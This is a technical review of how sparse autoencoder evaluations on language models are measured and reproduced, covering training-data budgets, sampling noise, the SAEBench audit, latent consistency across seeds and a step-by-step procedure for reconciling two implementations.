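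Good reconstruction on new text doesn't guarantee that latents keep their meaning there. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 SAE latents that indicate whether the model can answer a question and found that they transferred inconsistently between datasets.

### Training on 1% of the activations

SAEs are trained on very different amounts of data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used 5 to 50 million activations, while Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) tested how much data an SAE needs.

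Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on FineWeb, a large web corpus, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. They used four kinds of SAE: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains nested groups of latents so that the smaller groups also have to reconstruct the activation. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, and those for Qwen3-8B all had 65,536. Ghosh and colleagues scored the SAEs with SAEBench's default settings.

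The full budget was 500 million activations. For the smaller budgets, the code kept 1%, 5% or 10% of each fresh batch, which gives 5, 25 or 50 million. Even the smallest sample therefore spans the whole 500-million-token stream. Five million activations from a 5-million-token corpus would be less varied and might give worse results.

The table shows loss recovered for four of the settings, with randomly selected activations.

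| Model and SAE | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M | L0 at 5M | L0 at 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK, 16,384 latents, $k=80$ | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK, 65,536 latents, $k=80$ | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 86 | 87 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka, 65,536 latents, $k=80$ | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 340 | 279 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU, 16,384 latents, weakest penalty | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.969 | 1,208 | 1,145 |

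Most of the improvement comes early in training. Across the Gemma BatchTopK SAEs, training on the full budget beat training on 5 million activations by an average of 0.007 and training on 50 million by 0.002, though the second difference was not statistically significant. In the last row, the SAE trained on the most data scored worst.

It is unclear how long the smaller runs trained. The paper states that runs at every budget had the same number of optimisation steps, but also that the code used each selected activation once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true as written. If the smaller runs were shorter, the study varied training time along with data. If all runs were equally long, the smallest used each activation about 100 times.

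### Random and diverse samples

Ghosh and colleagues also compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling gives a more diverse sample but favours activations with large norms. At the 5-million budget, the activations it selected had a mean norm 29% above that of the full stream for Gemma, 34% for Qwen and 24% for Pythia. Random samples had almost exactly the same mean norm as the full stream.

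Farthest-point sampling lowered loss recovered for the Gemma BatchTopK SAEs by an average of 0.023 at 5 million activations, 0.009 at 25 million and 0.005 at 50 million. However, it also lowered L0. In one pair of SAEs with $k=80$ and a budget of 5 million activations, L0 was 51 with farthest-point sampling and 80 with random selection. This is probably because BatchTopK estimates its activation threshold during training, and a threshold suited to long vectors is too high for ordinary ones.

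With farthest-point sampling and 5 million activations, an SAE with $k=160$ had an L0 of 102 and recovered 0.964 of the loss. The random-selection SAE with an L0 of 80 recovered 0.979. Random selection gave better reconstruction with fewer active latents, so the difference in L0 can't explain its whole advantage.

The main result in favour of diverse samples is that they gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but some of this benefit may come from their lower L0. For the interpretability score, a language model describes a latent and the evaluator checks whether the description predicts when the latent is active. The sparser SAEs in the study tend to score higher anyway. Among the Gemma ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents and the full budget, the score rises from 0.71 at an L0 of 1,290 to 0.85 at an L0 of 84.

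### What a gap of 0.01 hides

Loss recovered for the Pythia Matryoshka SAE rises from 0.948 when trained on 5 million activations to 0.958 when trained on 500 million. Although the scores differ by only 0.01, the unrecovered part falls from 5.2% to 4.2%, so the SAE trained on less data increases the model's loss by 24% more. If zero ablation raises the loss by 8, the two SAEs raise it by about 0.42 and 0.34.

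The L0 values in this setting are also unexpectedly high. Both SAEs should have about 80 active latents per token, but they have 340 and 279. Extreme activations could explain this. Ghosh and colleagues excluded activations from training if their norm was more than ten times the reference norm, whereas SAEBench excludes only special tokens from scoring. If each 128-token sequence contains one outlier of a kind excluded from training, about 25,000 active latents on that token would raise the average from 80 to 279. The version with a quarter as many latents exceeds 80 by only 38, which is consistent with a similar fraction of its latents misfiring. If this explanation is right, the difference between 340 and 279 is weak evidence about sparsity on ordinary tokens.

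Rounding also limits the precision of the Gemma and Qwen scores. Every Gemma score above 0.98 is one of a few evenly spaced values, such as 0.982, 0.984, 0.985, 0.987 and 0.988. The Qwen scores have similar steps, but the Pythia scores don't. Ghosh and colleagues ran Gemma and Qwen in bfloat16 and Pythia in 32-bit precision, so the code probably rounded the Gemma and Qwen losses to bfloat16. Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/64. The average advantage of 0.002 for 500 million activations over 50 million is then about one rounding step. The Qwen BatchTopK SAE's score rises from 0.984 to 0.989, or about three steps, which corresponds to the loss increase falling from roughly 0.14 to 0.09.

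Other scores can change much more, and in the opposite direction. The score for removing spurious correlations fell from 0.28 to 0.18 as the training data for that Qwen SAE grew from 5 million to 500 million activations.

### Whether the same latents appear

Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the small-budget SAEs had the same latents as the 500-million one. They paired each small-budget SAE's latents one to one with those of the 500-million SAE to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent has a counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner, and it is shared if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7.

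| Model | SAE | Counterpart, 5M | Counterpart, 50M | Shared, 5M | Shared, 25M | Shared, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 76.2% | 85.3% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 66.6% | 83.5% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 69.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 66.1% | 84.7% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 73.9% | 79.9% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
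| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 47.2% | 69.4% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations come within about 0.01 of the loss recovered with the full budget on Gemma and Qwen, but share only 1–2% of their latents with the reference SAE. With more training, the shared fraction keeps rising after loss recovered has nearly levelled off.

Being counterparts is weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing. In one pair with a similarity below 0.2, automated descriptions linked one latent to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting. Both latents are number 2,782 in their respective SAEs, and the latents in another of the three published example pairs also share a number. These matches would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some latents may be counterparts because of their shared starting weights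 rather than anything the SAEs learned from the data.

The shared fractions also need to be compared with a ceiling, the fraction of latents shared by two SAEs trained on the full budget with different seeds. That fraction might be well under half, as Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B. Without a ceiling for each setting, it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from having less data.

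Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the dataset learns the same latents as one trained on all of it if two conditions hold. Training must approach the best possible solution as the dataset grows, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. The disagreement between seeds suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that more data will make latents reproducible.

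### Held-out text and dataset versions

An evaluator should score an SAE on text that it didn't see in training, because the SAE may reconstruct familiar activations better than new ones. The risk is greatest when training makes several passes over a small dataset, as in the 2023 paper, where training took up to three passes. If training uses each activation only once, every batch is new when the code computes its loss, so the training loss is already close to a held-out score.

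*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) used the training split of the "uncopyrighted" Pile for training and random batches from its validation split for evaluation. This description lets others sample from the same pool of text. Evaluating on a different corpus does not rule out overlap with the training data, since two web corpora can contain copies of the same page.

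A corpus's name may not identify the exact text used. "The Pile" can mean the original or the uncopyrighted version, which omits some sources and so changes the mixture of text and the variance of the activations. Even with identical files, an evaluator who takes the first 2,000 documents gets different text from one who shuffles the corpus before taking 2,000.

Sometimes outsiders can't obtain the evaluation text. Lieberum and colleagues computed their default scores for Gemma Scope on text from the distribution used to pretrain Gemma 1, which Google has not released. Anyone else has to use another corpus, so a different score isn't evidence that either side made an error.

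Two groups can check whether they used the same text by comparing the intact model's loss, which doesn't involve the SAE. If their losses differ at the same context length and precision, with the same positions counted, then either the texts differ or one group is running the language model incorrectly. Matching losses are weaker evidence, since different texts can be equally predictable, but comparing the token IDs shows whether the texts are the same.

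## Sampling noise and random seeds

Two groups that score the same SAE with the same code and settings still get different scores by chance if they sample different text from the corpus. Retraining the SAE adds more randomness. An evaluator needs to know how large these random differences are before attributing a gap in scores to a bug or a better SAE.

### Four sources of noise

| Source | What varies | What stays fixed |
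|---|---|---|
| Evaluation sample | The text drawn from the corpus | The SAE and the scoring code |
| Evaluation seed | Random choices in the scoring code, such as which latents to test | The SAE |
| Training seed | The SAE's initial weights, and sometimes the order of the data | The training recipe |
| Checkpoint | The point in training at which the code saves the weights | The training run |

One seed in the code often controls several sources of randomness, as in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. When it does, comparing seeds can't show how much each source contributes.

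Researchers evaluating one released SAE only need to account for variation from the evaluation sample and the evaluation seed. To show that one architecture beats another, they also need to account for variation from the training seed and the checkpoint, which more evaluation text does not reduce. For example, if the spliced loss has a standard deviation of 0.002 across text samples and 0.006 across training seeds, the combined standard deviation is 0.0063, and using ten times as much text lowers it only to 0.0060.

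### Resampling sequences instead of tokens

SAEBench measures the loss on about 410,000 tokens, but these tokens carry less information than 410,000 independent observations because tokens in one sequence share a topic and a style, and each activation depends on the tokens before it. If an SAE reconstructs one token of a legal contract badly, it will probably reconstruct the neighbouring tokens badly too.

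For $S$ sequences of $m$ tokens, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the per-token score and $\rho$ the average correlation between two tokens in the same sequence. The variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Sm}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big).$$

With 128-token sequences, a correlation of only 0.05 between tokens in the same sequence multiplies the variance of the mean loss by 7.35. The 410,000 tokens then give an estimate about as precise as 56,000 independent tokens would. If the per-token loss has a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the mean is 0.013, whereas a formula that assumes independence gives 0.005.

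Bootstrapping over sequences avoids estimating $\rho$. For explained variance, the evaluator stores two totals for each sequence, the squared error and the squared distance from the overall mean activation. They then draw $S$ sequences at random with replacement, add up both totals, and compute the score. They repeat this 1,000 times without rerunning the language model, and the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the corpus contains long documents cut into several sequences, the evaluator should resample whole documents, because neighbouring sequences are also related.

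Resampling individual tokens can make the confidence interval too wide as well as too narrow. In GPT-2, the first token of each sequence can account for most of the variance. A sample of 100 sequences contains 100 first tokens, but resampling its tokens individually gives anywhere from about 80 to 120, which changes the total variance by up to 20%. Resampling whole sequences avoids this because every resample contains exactly 100 first tokens.

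To compare two SAEs, the evaluator should score both on the same text and bootstrap the difference. Some sequences are much harder to predict than others, and this variation cancels out in the difference. Suppose the standard deviation across sequences is 0.6 for the intact model's loss and 0.05 for the increase in loss caused by the SAE. Over 3,200 sequences, the standard errors are about 0.011 and 0.0009, respectively.

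A confidence interval covers only random variation. For the layer 1 SAE on GPT-2 small, Marks got 5.95 and Bloom got 3.33. With enough text, each could have put a narrow interval around his own result, and neither interval would have included the other's.

### Counting dead latents

A dead latent is one that never activates. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that scores SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions, counts the latents that never activate on the evaluation set. With real text, this count depends heavily on the size of the set, because it also includes latents that activate too rarely to appear in a small sample.

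If a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance that it never activates in $N$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^N$. For a latent active on 1 token in 10,000, the chance of missing it in 8,192 tokens is $0.9999^{8192}$, or 44%. The table gives this chance for other activation rates, at Marks's sample size and at the two sample sizes SAEBench uses for loss and sparsity.

| Latent active on | 8,192 tokens | 410,000 tokens | 4.1 million tokens |
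|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.03% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 44% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 92% | 1.7% | about 0 |
| 1 token in 1,000,000 | 99% | 66% | 1.7% |

Real latents are easier to miss because they tend to activate in bursts. A latent for chess notation may be active ten times in one sequence and then not for thousands of sequences. Suppose a latent is active on 1 token in 10,000, but always on ten tokens in any 128-token sequence where it appears. Only about 1 sequence in 780 contains it. A sample of 8,192 tokens has 64 sequences, so the chance of missing the latent is 92%, compared with 44% if its activations were independent across tokens.

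This supports Marks's explanation for seeing only 46% of the layer 1 latents on OpenWebText when Bloom had reported 83.4%. Marks would still have seen a latent that activated at a rate just under 1 in 1,000, so many of the missing ones must have activated much more rarely or in bursts.

If a latent never activates in $N$ independent tokens, an evaluator can report with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about $3/N$. For 8,192 tokens this limit is about 1 in 2,700, so "not seen in 8,192 tokens" is a more accurate label than "dead". Mistaking rare latents for dead ones is a much smaller problem in SynthSAEBench, where samples are independent and the rarest known direction has a base rate of 1 in 2,000.

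### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit that tested SAEBench in three ways. He rescored fixed SAEs with new evaluation seeds, compared different SAEs throughout training, and scored SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where he could check the results against the known directions.

For the first design, he ran each evaluation five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The table shows some of the results. Sparse probing trains a classifier on only a few latents, and sae-probes is a version with 113 datasets instead of 5. RAVEL's disentangle score measures whether an evaluator can use latents to change one fact about an entity, such as which country a city is in, without changing others. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switch off latents and measure the effect on classifiers.

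| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

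The last column applies when someone scores two SAEs once each. Suppose both have the same true score, and reseeding makes each measurement vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2$. An evaluator who knew $\sigma$ exactly would expect 95% of chance differences to be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$. Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between $0.6s$ and $2.9s$. To allow for this, he replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

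$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

By this rule, a gap of 0.005 on sae-probes is not evidence that one SAE is better, because the threshold is 0.008. The thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. Chanin writes that the noise varied by up to a factor of about two between the four SAEs he tested, but his results show a much wider range for some metrics. The standard deviation of SCR with 500 latents was 0.060 for a GPT-2 small SAE and 0.007 for a Llama 3.1 8B one. Someone who compares two equally good SAEs on 34 metrics should also expect one or two differences to exceed their thresholds by chance.

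Averaging over several evaluation seeds lowers the threshold. For $R$ seeds per SAE, Chanin gives the formula $t_{0.025,\,2R-2}\; s\sqrt{2/R}$ and puts this at roughly $1.6s$ for three seeds and $1.0s$ for five. The formula actually gives about $2.27s$ and $1.46s$, so anyone who uses the smaller figures will mistake some noise for real differences.

The audit reports no reseed noise for explained variance or spliced loss, so evaluators can't use the thresholds to settle disagreements about those scores. They have to bootstrap the scores instead.

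Chanin also compared his average scores for a smaller Gemma Scope SAE with the results that SAEBench's developers had published for it. Eight of the nine scores agreed to within 0.012, and the other, SCR with 500 latents, differed by 0.042. Three of the differences are larger than one standard deviation, although Chanin describes them all as well within it. For example, the automated interpretability score differs by 0.008 and has a standard deviation of 0.003. However, one standard deviation is too strict a test for comparing an average of five runs with a single published run. The 95% threshold is $2.776\,s\sqrt{1+1/5} \approx 3.04s$, and all nine differences are below it.

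Some of these scores can be reproduced even when the SAE's reconstructions are useless. Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each latent was paired with another latent's direction. Sparse probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the encoder, but RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

### Which metrics separate similar SAEs

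For the second design, Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. The first group had four quite different SAEs: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at $k=50$, and one of each at $k=100$. He divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter between checkpoints that remained after removing each run's overall trend. This ratio was 14.2 for explained variance and mean squared error, 10.4 for KL divergence and 8.4 for the language model's loss. The best of the other metrics, sae-probes, reached 6.6, and automated interpretability only 1.8.

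Reconstruction metrics had an advantage here because two of the SAEs had twice as many active latents as the others, which makes reconstruction easier. The second group, a fairer test, had four variants of one Matryoshka design, all with $k=100$, that differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and split the variance of every metric into three parts.

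| Metric | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of latents alive | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Language model loss | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| KL divergence | 12% | 4% | 84% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

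Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 metrics, which is Chanin's threshold for reliable evidence of a difference. These seven were explained variance, mean squared error, cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the fraction of latents alive, RAVEL disentangle, and two versions of sae-probes. The first three measure nearly the same thing, so fewer than seven independent metrics met the threshold.

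The four variants ranked in the same order on explained variance for all three seeds. On sparse probing with one latent, a different variant came first for each seed, so the winner from a single seed would mostly have reflected chance. Differences between checkpoints account for 61% of the variation in explained variance, but some of that is real improvement during training rather than noise.

The 20% threshold comes from simulated noise, which exceeded it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. The simulation treats all checkpoints as independent, but checkpoints from one run share a training seed. If all the noise came from the training seed, the average over three runs would have a third of the variance of a single run, and differences between variants would account for about 25% of the total variance even if the variants were equally good.

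Explained variance does not have this problem because it varies very little between training seeds. For RAVEL disentangle, the variance between variants is only 2.9 times what seed differences would produce by chance, below the 4.1 that an F-test requires at the 5% level. KL divergence easily passes the same test with a ratio of 9, although it does not meet Chanin's threshold. The language model's loss has a ratio of about 4.0, so its evidence is borderline.

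Chanin recommends against using TPP and SCR at all. To compute SCR, the evaluator trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. To compute TPP, the evaluator switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. On synthetic data, SCR with 10 latents ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with true SAE quality was +0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500. TPP's correlation was about zero with 10 latents.

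### What a reproduced score says about the latents

SAEs trained with different seeds have nearly the same explained variance but often learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on an MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different initial weights. They counted shared latents by the rule that Ghosh and colleagues later used, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

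By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents shared about 30%. Even when one SAE for Pythia-160M was compared with eight others, about 35% of its latents had no counterpart in any of them. The overlap fell with more latents or a higher $k$, and rose with longer training.

Many of the unshared latents look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Its similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE was 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that would have appeared with another seed.

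Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement across 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2. On average, a latent had a probability of about 0.75 of reappearing in another SAE. Their SAEs were smaller, with 16,384 latents, and they compared only decoder directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 30% or 42%. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

They then switched off some latents that nearly always reappear, and four times as many that almost never do, because the second kind are active less often and more weakly. Explained variance and the language model's loss worsened much more when they switched off the recurring latents, which helps explain why SAEs with different latents can get the same score.

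Another possible reason is that the SAEs divide up the same space in different ways. Suppose four latents of one SAE point along four perpendicular axes, and four latents of a second SAE point along $(1,1,1,1)/2$, $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$, $(1,-1,1,-1)/2$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)/2$. Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but every cosine similarity between them is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent counts as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the unstable latents span similar subspaces across seeds. However, these subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation's width, so two of them would overlap considerably by chance.

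Similarity scores need a random baseline because, with thousands of latents to choose from, even a random direction has a fairly similar match. For $M$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the highest cosine similarity with a given direction is typically a little below $\sqrt{2\ln M/d}$. This is 0.16 for 24,576 latents in GPT-2 small, so an average best match of 0.16 would show no more agreement than chance.

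In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, relative to a random baseline. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when the similarity between decoders was still at the random level. The similarity rose for more than 1,000 passes, reaching 0.73, or 2.44 times the baseline. On Pythia-410M, with enough training, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline.

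*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same problem in SAEs trained on a limited store of saved activations. Reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is within 1.5% of the random baseline. Retraining such an SAE with a different seed could therefore reproduce its published explained variance exactly, even though the two sets of latents would be about as similar as random directions. The training budgets were small, however, and the finding doesn't carry over to SAEs trained on billions of tokens, such as those of Paulo and Belrose.

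Consistency across seeds also depends on the SAE architecture. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several architectures on DINOv2, an image model, at an L0 of about 32. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all had an explained variance of 0.95 or 0.96, with almost no spread across seeds. The average similarity of matched latents was 0.88 for TopK, 0.81 for BatchTopK and 0.67 for Matryoshka. ReLU SAEs scored 0.75, below TopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones on GPT-2. The ranking may depend on the model or the comparison method, so neither result shows that one architecture is more reproducible in general.

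Latents can recur across seeds and reconstruct activations well without being correct. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known directions best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, improved reconstruction without learning the right directions. An evaluator could therefore reproduce both reconstruction scores exactly and still choose the worse set of latents.

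Tests beyond reconstruction don't always detect this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with some of their weights frozen at, or kept close to, random values. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72). *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should report agreement across training runs alongside reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement keeps rising after loss recovered has nearly levelled off, so the two metrics provide different information.

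### Automated interpretability scores

Automated interpretability scores are much harder to reproduce than explained variance, even for a fixed SAE. One language model describes a latent from examples of text, and a second model uses the description to predict where the latent is active. The score depends on the examples, the wording of the description, and the second model.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four of these choices for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. For each choice they computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the scores are no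 more alike for the same latent than for different ones.

The table shows their results for Pythia-160M on two common scores. In simulation, the second model predicts the latent's activation on every token, while in detection it predicts only which sequences activate the latent.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 |
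| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Differences between draws of examples from the same corpus accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, compared with less than 7% for the SAE's architecture. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as ten latents chosen at random would.

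These results are compatible with Chanin's standard deviation of only 0.004 for the SAEBench interpretability score. That score is an average over 1,000 latents, so it can be stable even when the scores for individual latents are very unstable. Independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13 per latent would give the average a standard deviation of about 0.004.

Architectures can still be compared even though architecture accounts for a small share of the variance, because scoring more latents reduces the noise from the draw without removing any real difference between the SAEs. The effect of the corpus remains, and it moved the average simulation score on Pythia-160M between 0.57 and 0.71. Two groups that use different corpora can therefore disagree by 0.14 on the same SAE, however many latents they score. Someone selecting the ten most interpretable latents for further study can't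 average over latents, and has to repeat the draw for each one.

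## A standard evaluation procedure

Researchers don't have to make every choice in the pipeline from scratch. SAEBench supplies shared evaluation code, SAELens loads and scores SAEs from many releases, and Neuronpedia publishes the settings of individual SAEs. But researchers who use all three can still load an SAE incorrectly or compare scores computed with different formulas.

### What SAEBench fixes

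SAEBench keeps the settings of each evaluation in a configuration file, with the values from the paper as defaults. The documentation, *SAE Bench*, also describes a branch called `stable_paper_version`, which pins every dependency to an exact version. The main branch is updated as SAELens and other libraries change, so two people running SAEBench may be using different code. If the developers replaced the formula for explained variance on the main branch, as Heimersheim proposed, the pinned branch would presumably still compute the old one. Papers that report a SAEBench score should therefore give the version number or commit.

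Karvonen and colleagues required all their metrics to be deterministic, which can only hold for a fixed seed, since Chanin's scores changed when he used a different seed. The documentation also recommends using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because some evaluations include a training step whose result depends slightly on batch size. The automated interpretability score uses GPT-4o mini as its judge, and OpenAI could change or withdraw that hosted model even if the evaluation code is pinned.

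The benchmark's baseline SAEs are as useful as its code. They cover seven architectures, three widths and six target L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640), and all were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Someone with a new architecture can train it with the same scripts and compare it with published results.

SAEs with a sparsity penalty often miss their target L0, so their scores are rarely measured at the same L0 as those of a TopK SAE. Suppose a BatchTopK SAE raises the loss by 0.16 at an L0 of 80, and two JumpReLU SAEs raise it by 0.20 at an L0 of 65 and by 0.14 at 110. Comparing the BatchTopK SAE with the JumpReLU SAE closest in L0 gives a gap of 0.04. Interpolating between the two JumpReLU SAEs gives an increase of about 0.18 at an L0 of 80, so half of that gap comes from the mismatch in L0. The need to interpolate is a practical reason to follow the advice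 to train SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200.

Baselines can change too. Karvonen and colleagues published a first set of results in December 2024 and announced a second, with new SAEs, in March 2025. Neuronpedia keeps them as separate releases, labelled "Dec 24" and "Jan 25". In the first, ReLU SAEs had low feature absorption, a fault in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive because a more specific latent has taken over its role. After a change to the ReLU training method, they had the highest absorption of all. The developers think dead latents had caused the earlier result, but the definition of absorption also changed. The December version required a single other latent to account for at least 40% of the missing concept, while the later paper dropped that threshold and let several latents account for the concept together. An absorption score quoted without its release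 could therefore be based on either definition.

SAEBench can't check whether the evaluator loaded the SAE correctly. It accepts any object with an `encode()` function, a `decode()` function and a few configuration values, so the evaluator has to get the hook point, scaling, decoder bias and thresholds right. If they get one wrong, everyone who uses the same object will reproduce the incorrect score.

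The benchmark's online introduction also gives a formula for loss recovered but describes explained variance only in words, and that description fits all the formulas in use. It lists loss recovered as ranging from 0 to 1, although an SAE that raises the loss more than zero ablation does scores below 0.

### What SAELens and Neuronpedia record

SAELens identifies each SAE by a release name and an SAE name, which is more precise than "the layer 12 SAE". Its SAEs accept activations from any framework, including Hugging Face and nnsight. The SAELens documentation demonstrates this by encoding a random tensor as wide as Gemma 2 2B's activations. The example runs without an error, so a successful run doesn't show that the activations were correct.

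The library also has an evaluation runner, which users can call from Python as `run_evals()` or start from the command line. According to the SAELens release notes, version 6.14.2 of 10 October 2025 made the function's default behaviour match the command line's. The entry doesn't list the defaults that changed, so readers can't tell which older scores the mismatch affected. Version 6.14.1, from the same day, corrected tutorial notebooks that read the BOS setting from the wrong part of the configuration. Evaluators can guard against such changes by setting every option explicitly and saving the options with the results.

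The sample configuration in SAELens' *Training SAEs* sets the context length to 256, the precision to 32 bits and the seed to 42. It also turns on decoder bias subtraction and scales activations by their average length. An evaluator needs these settings to run the SAE as its developer did, and also has to make other choices, such as which tokens to exclude and which formula to apply.

Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the page for the layer 0 SAE in Bloom's GPT-2 small release, shows a shorter list of eight settings: the number of latents, data type, hook point, layer, architecture, activation function, context length and dataset. Marks could have quickly traced his failed replication to the context length of 128. A "Show All" button opens more fields, which evaluators should check before concluding that a setting is undocumented.

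### Reconciling two implementations on one batch

When two groups get different scores, they can find the cause by running one small batch through both programs and comparing the outputs after each step. Both programs start each step from the same file, which holds the saved output of the previous step, so any new difference must come from the current step. If each program used its own output instead, one early error would make all the later results differ.

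The batch should contain real text and at least one sequence that needs padding. Eight rows of 128 positions are enough, for example seven full sequences and one 40-token text with 88 padding tokens. For GPT-2 small, the activations take up about 3 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Both programs should use 32-bit precision and the plain attention routine to keep rounding errors small.

| Step | Both programs start from | Results to compare |
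|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw text | Token IDs and masks |
| 2 | Token IDs | Intact loss at each position, activations |
| 3 | Activations | Latents and reconstructions |
| 4 | Reconstructions | Spliced loss at each position |
| 5 | All saved tensors | Final scores |

**Token IDs** are whole numbers and must match exactly. An extra token at the start of every row is probably a BOS token. If the short text starts at position 0 in one program and position 88 in the other, the programs pad on different sides. If the rows have different lengths, the programs cut the text differently. Marks and Bloom would probably have found their problem at this step, because Bloom's rows would have been 128 tokens long and Marks's would have been longer.

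The groups should also compare which positions each program counts. In the example batch, a program that excludes only filler counts 936 activations, and one that also drops the first token of every row counts 928. The loss needs a separate mask because the last real token of the short text has filler as its "next token". Without that prediction, the batch has 928 predictions.

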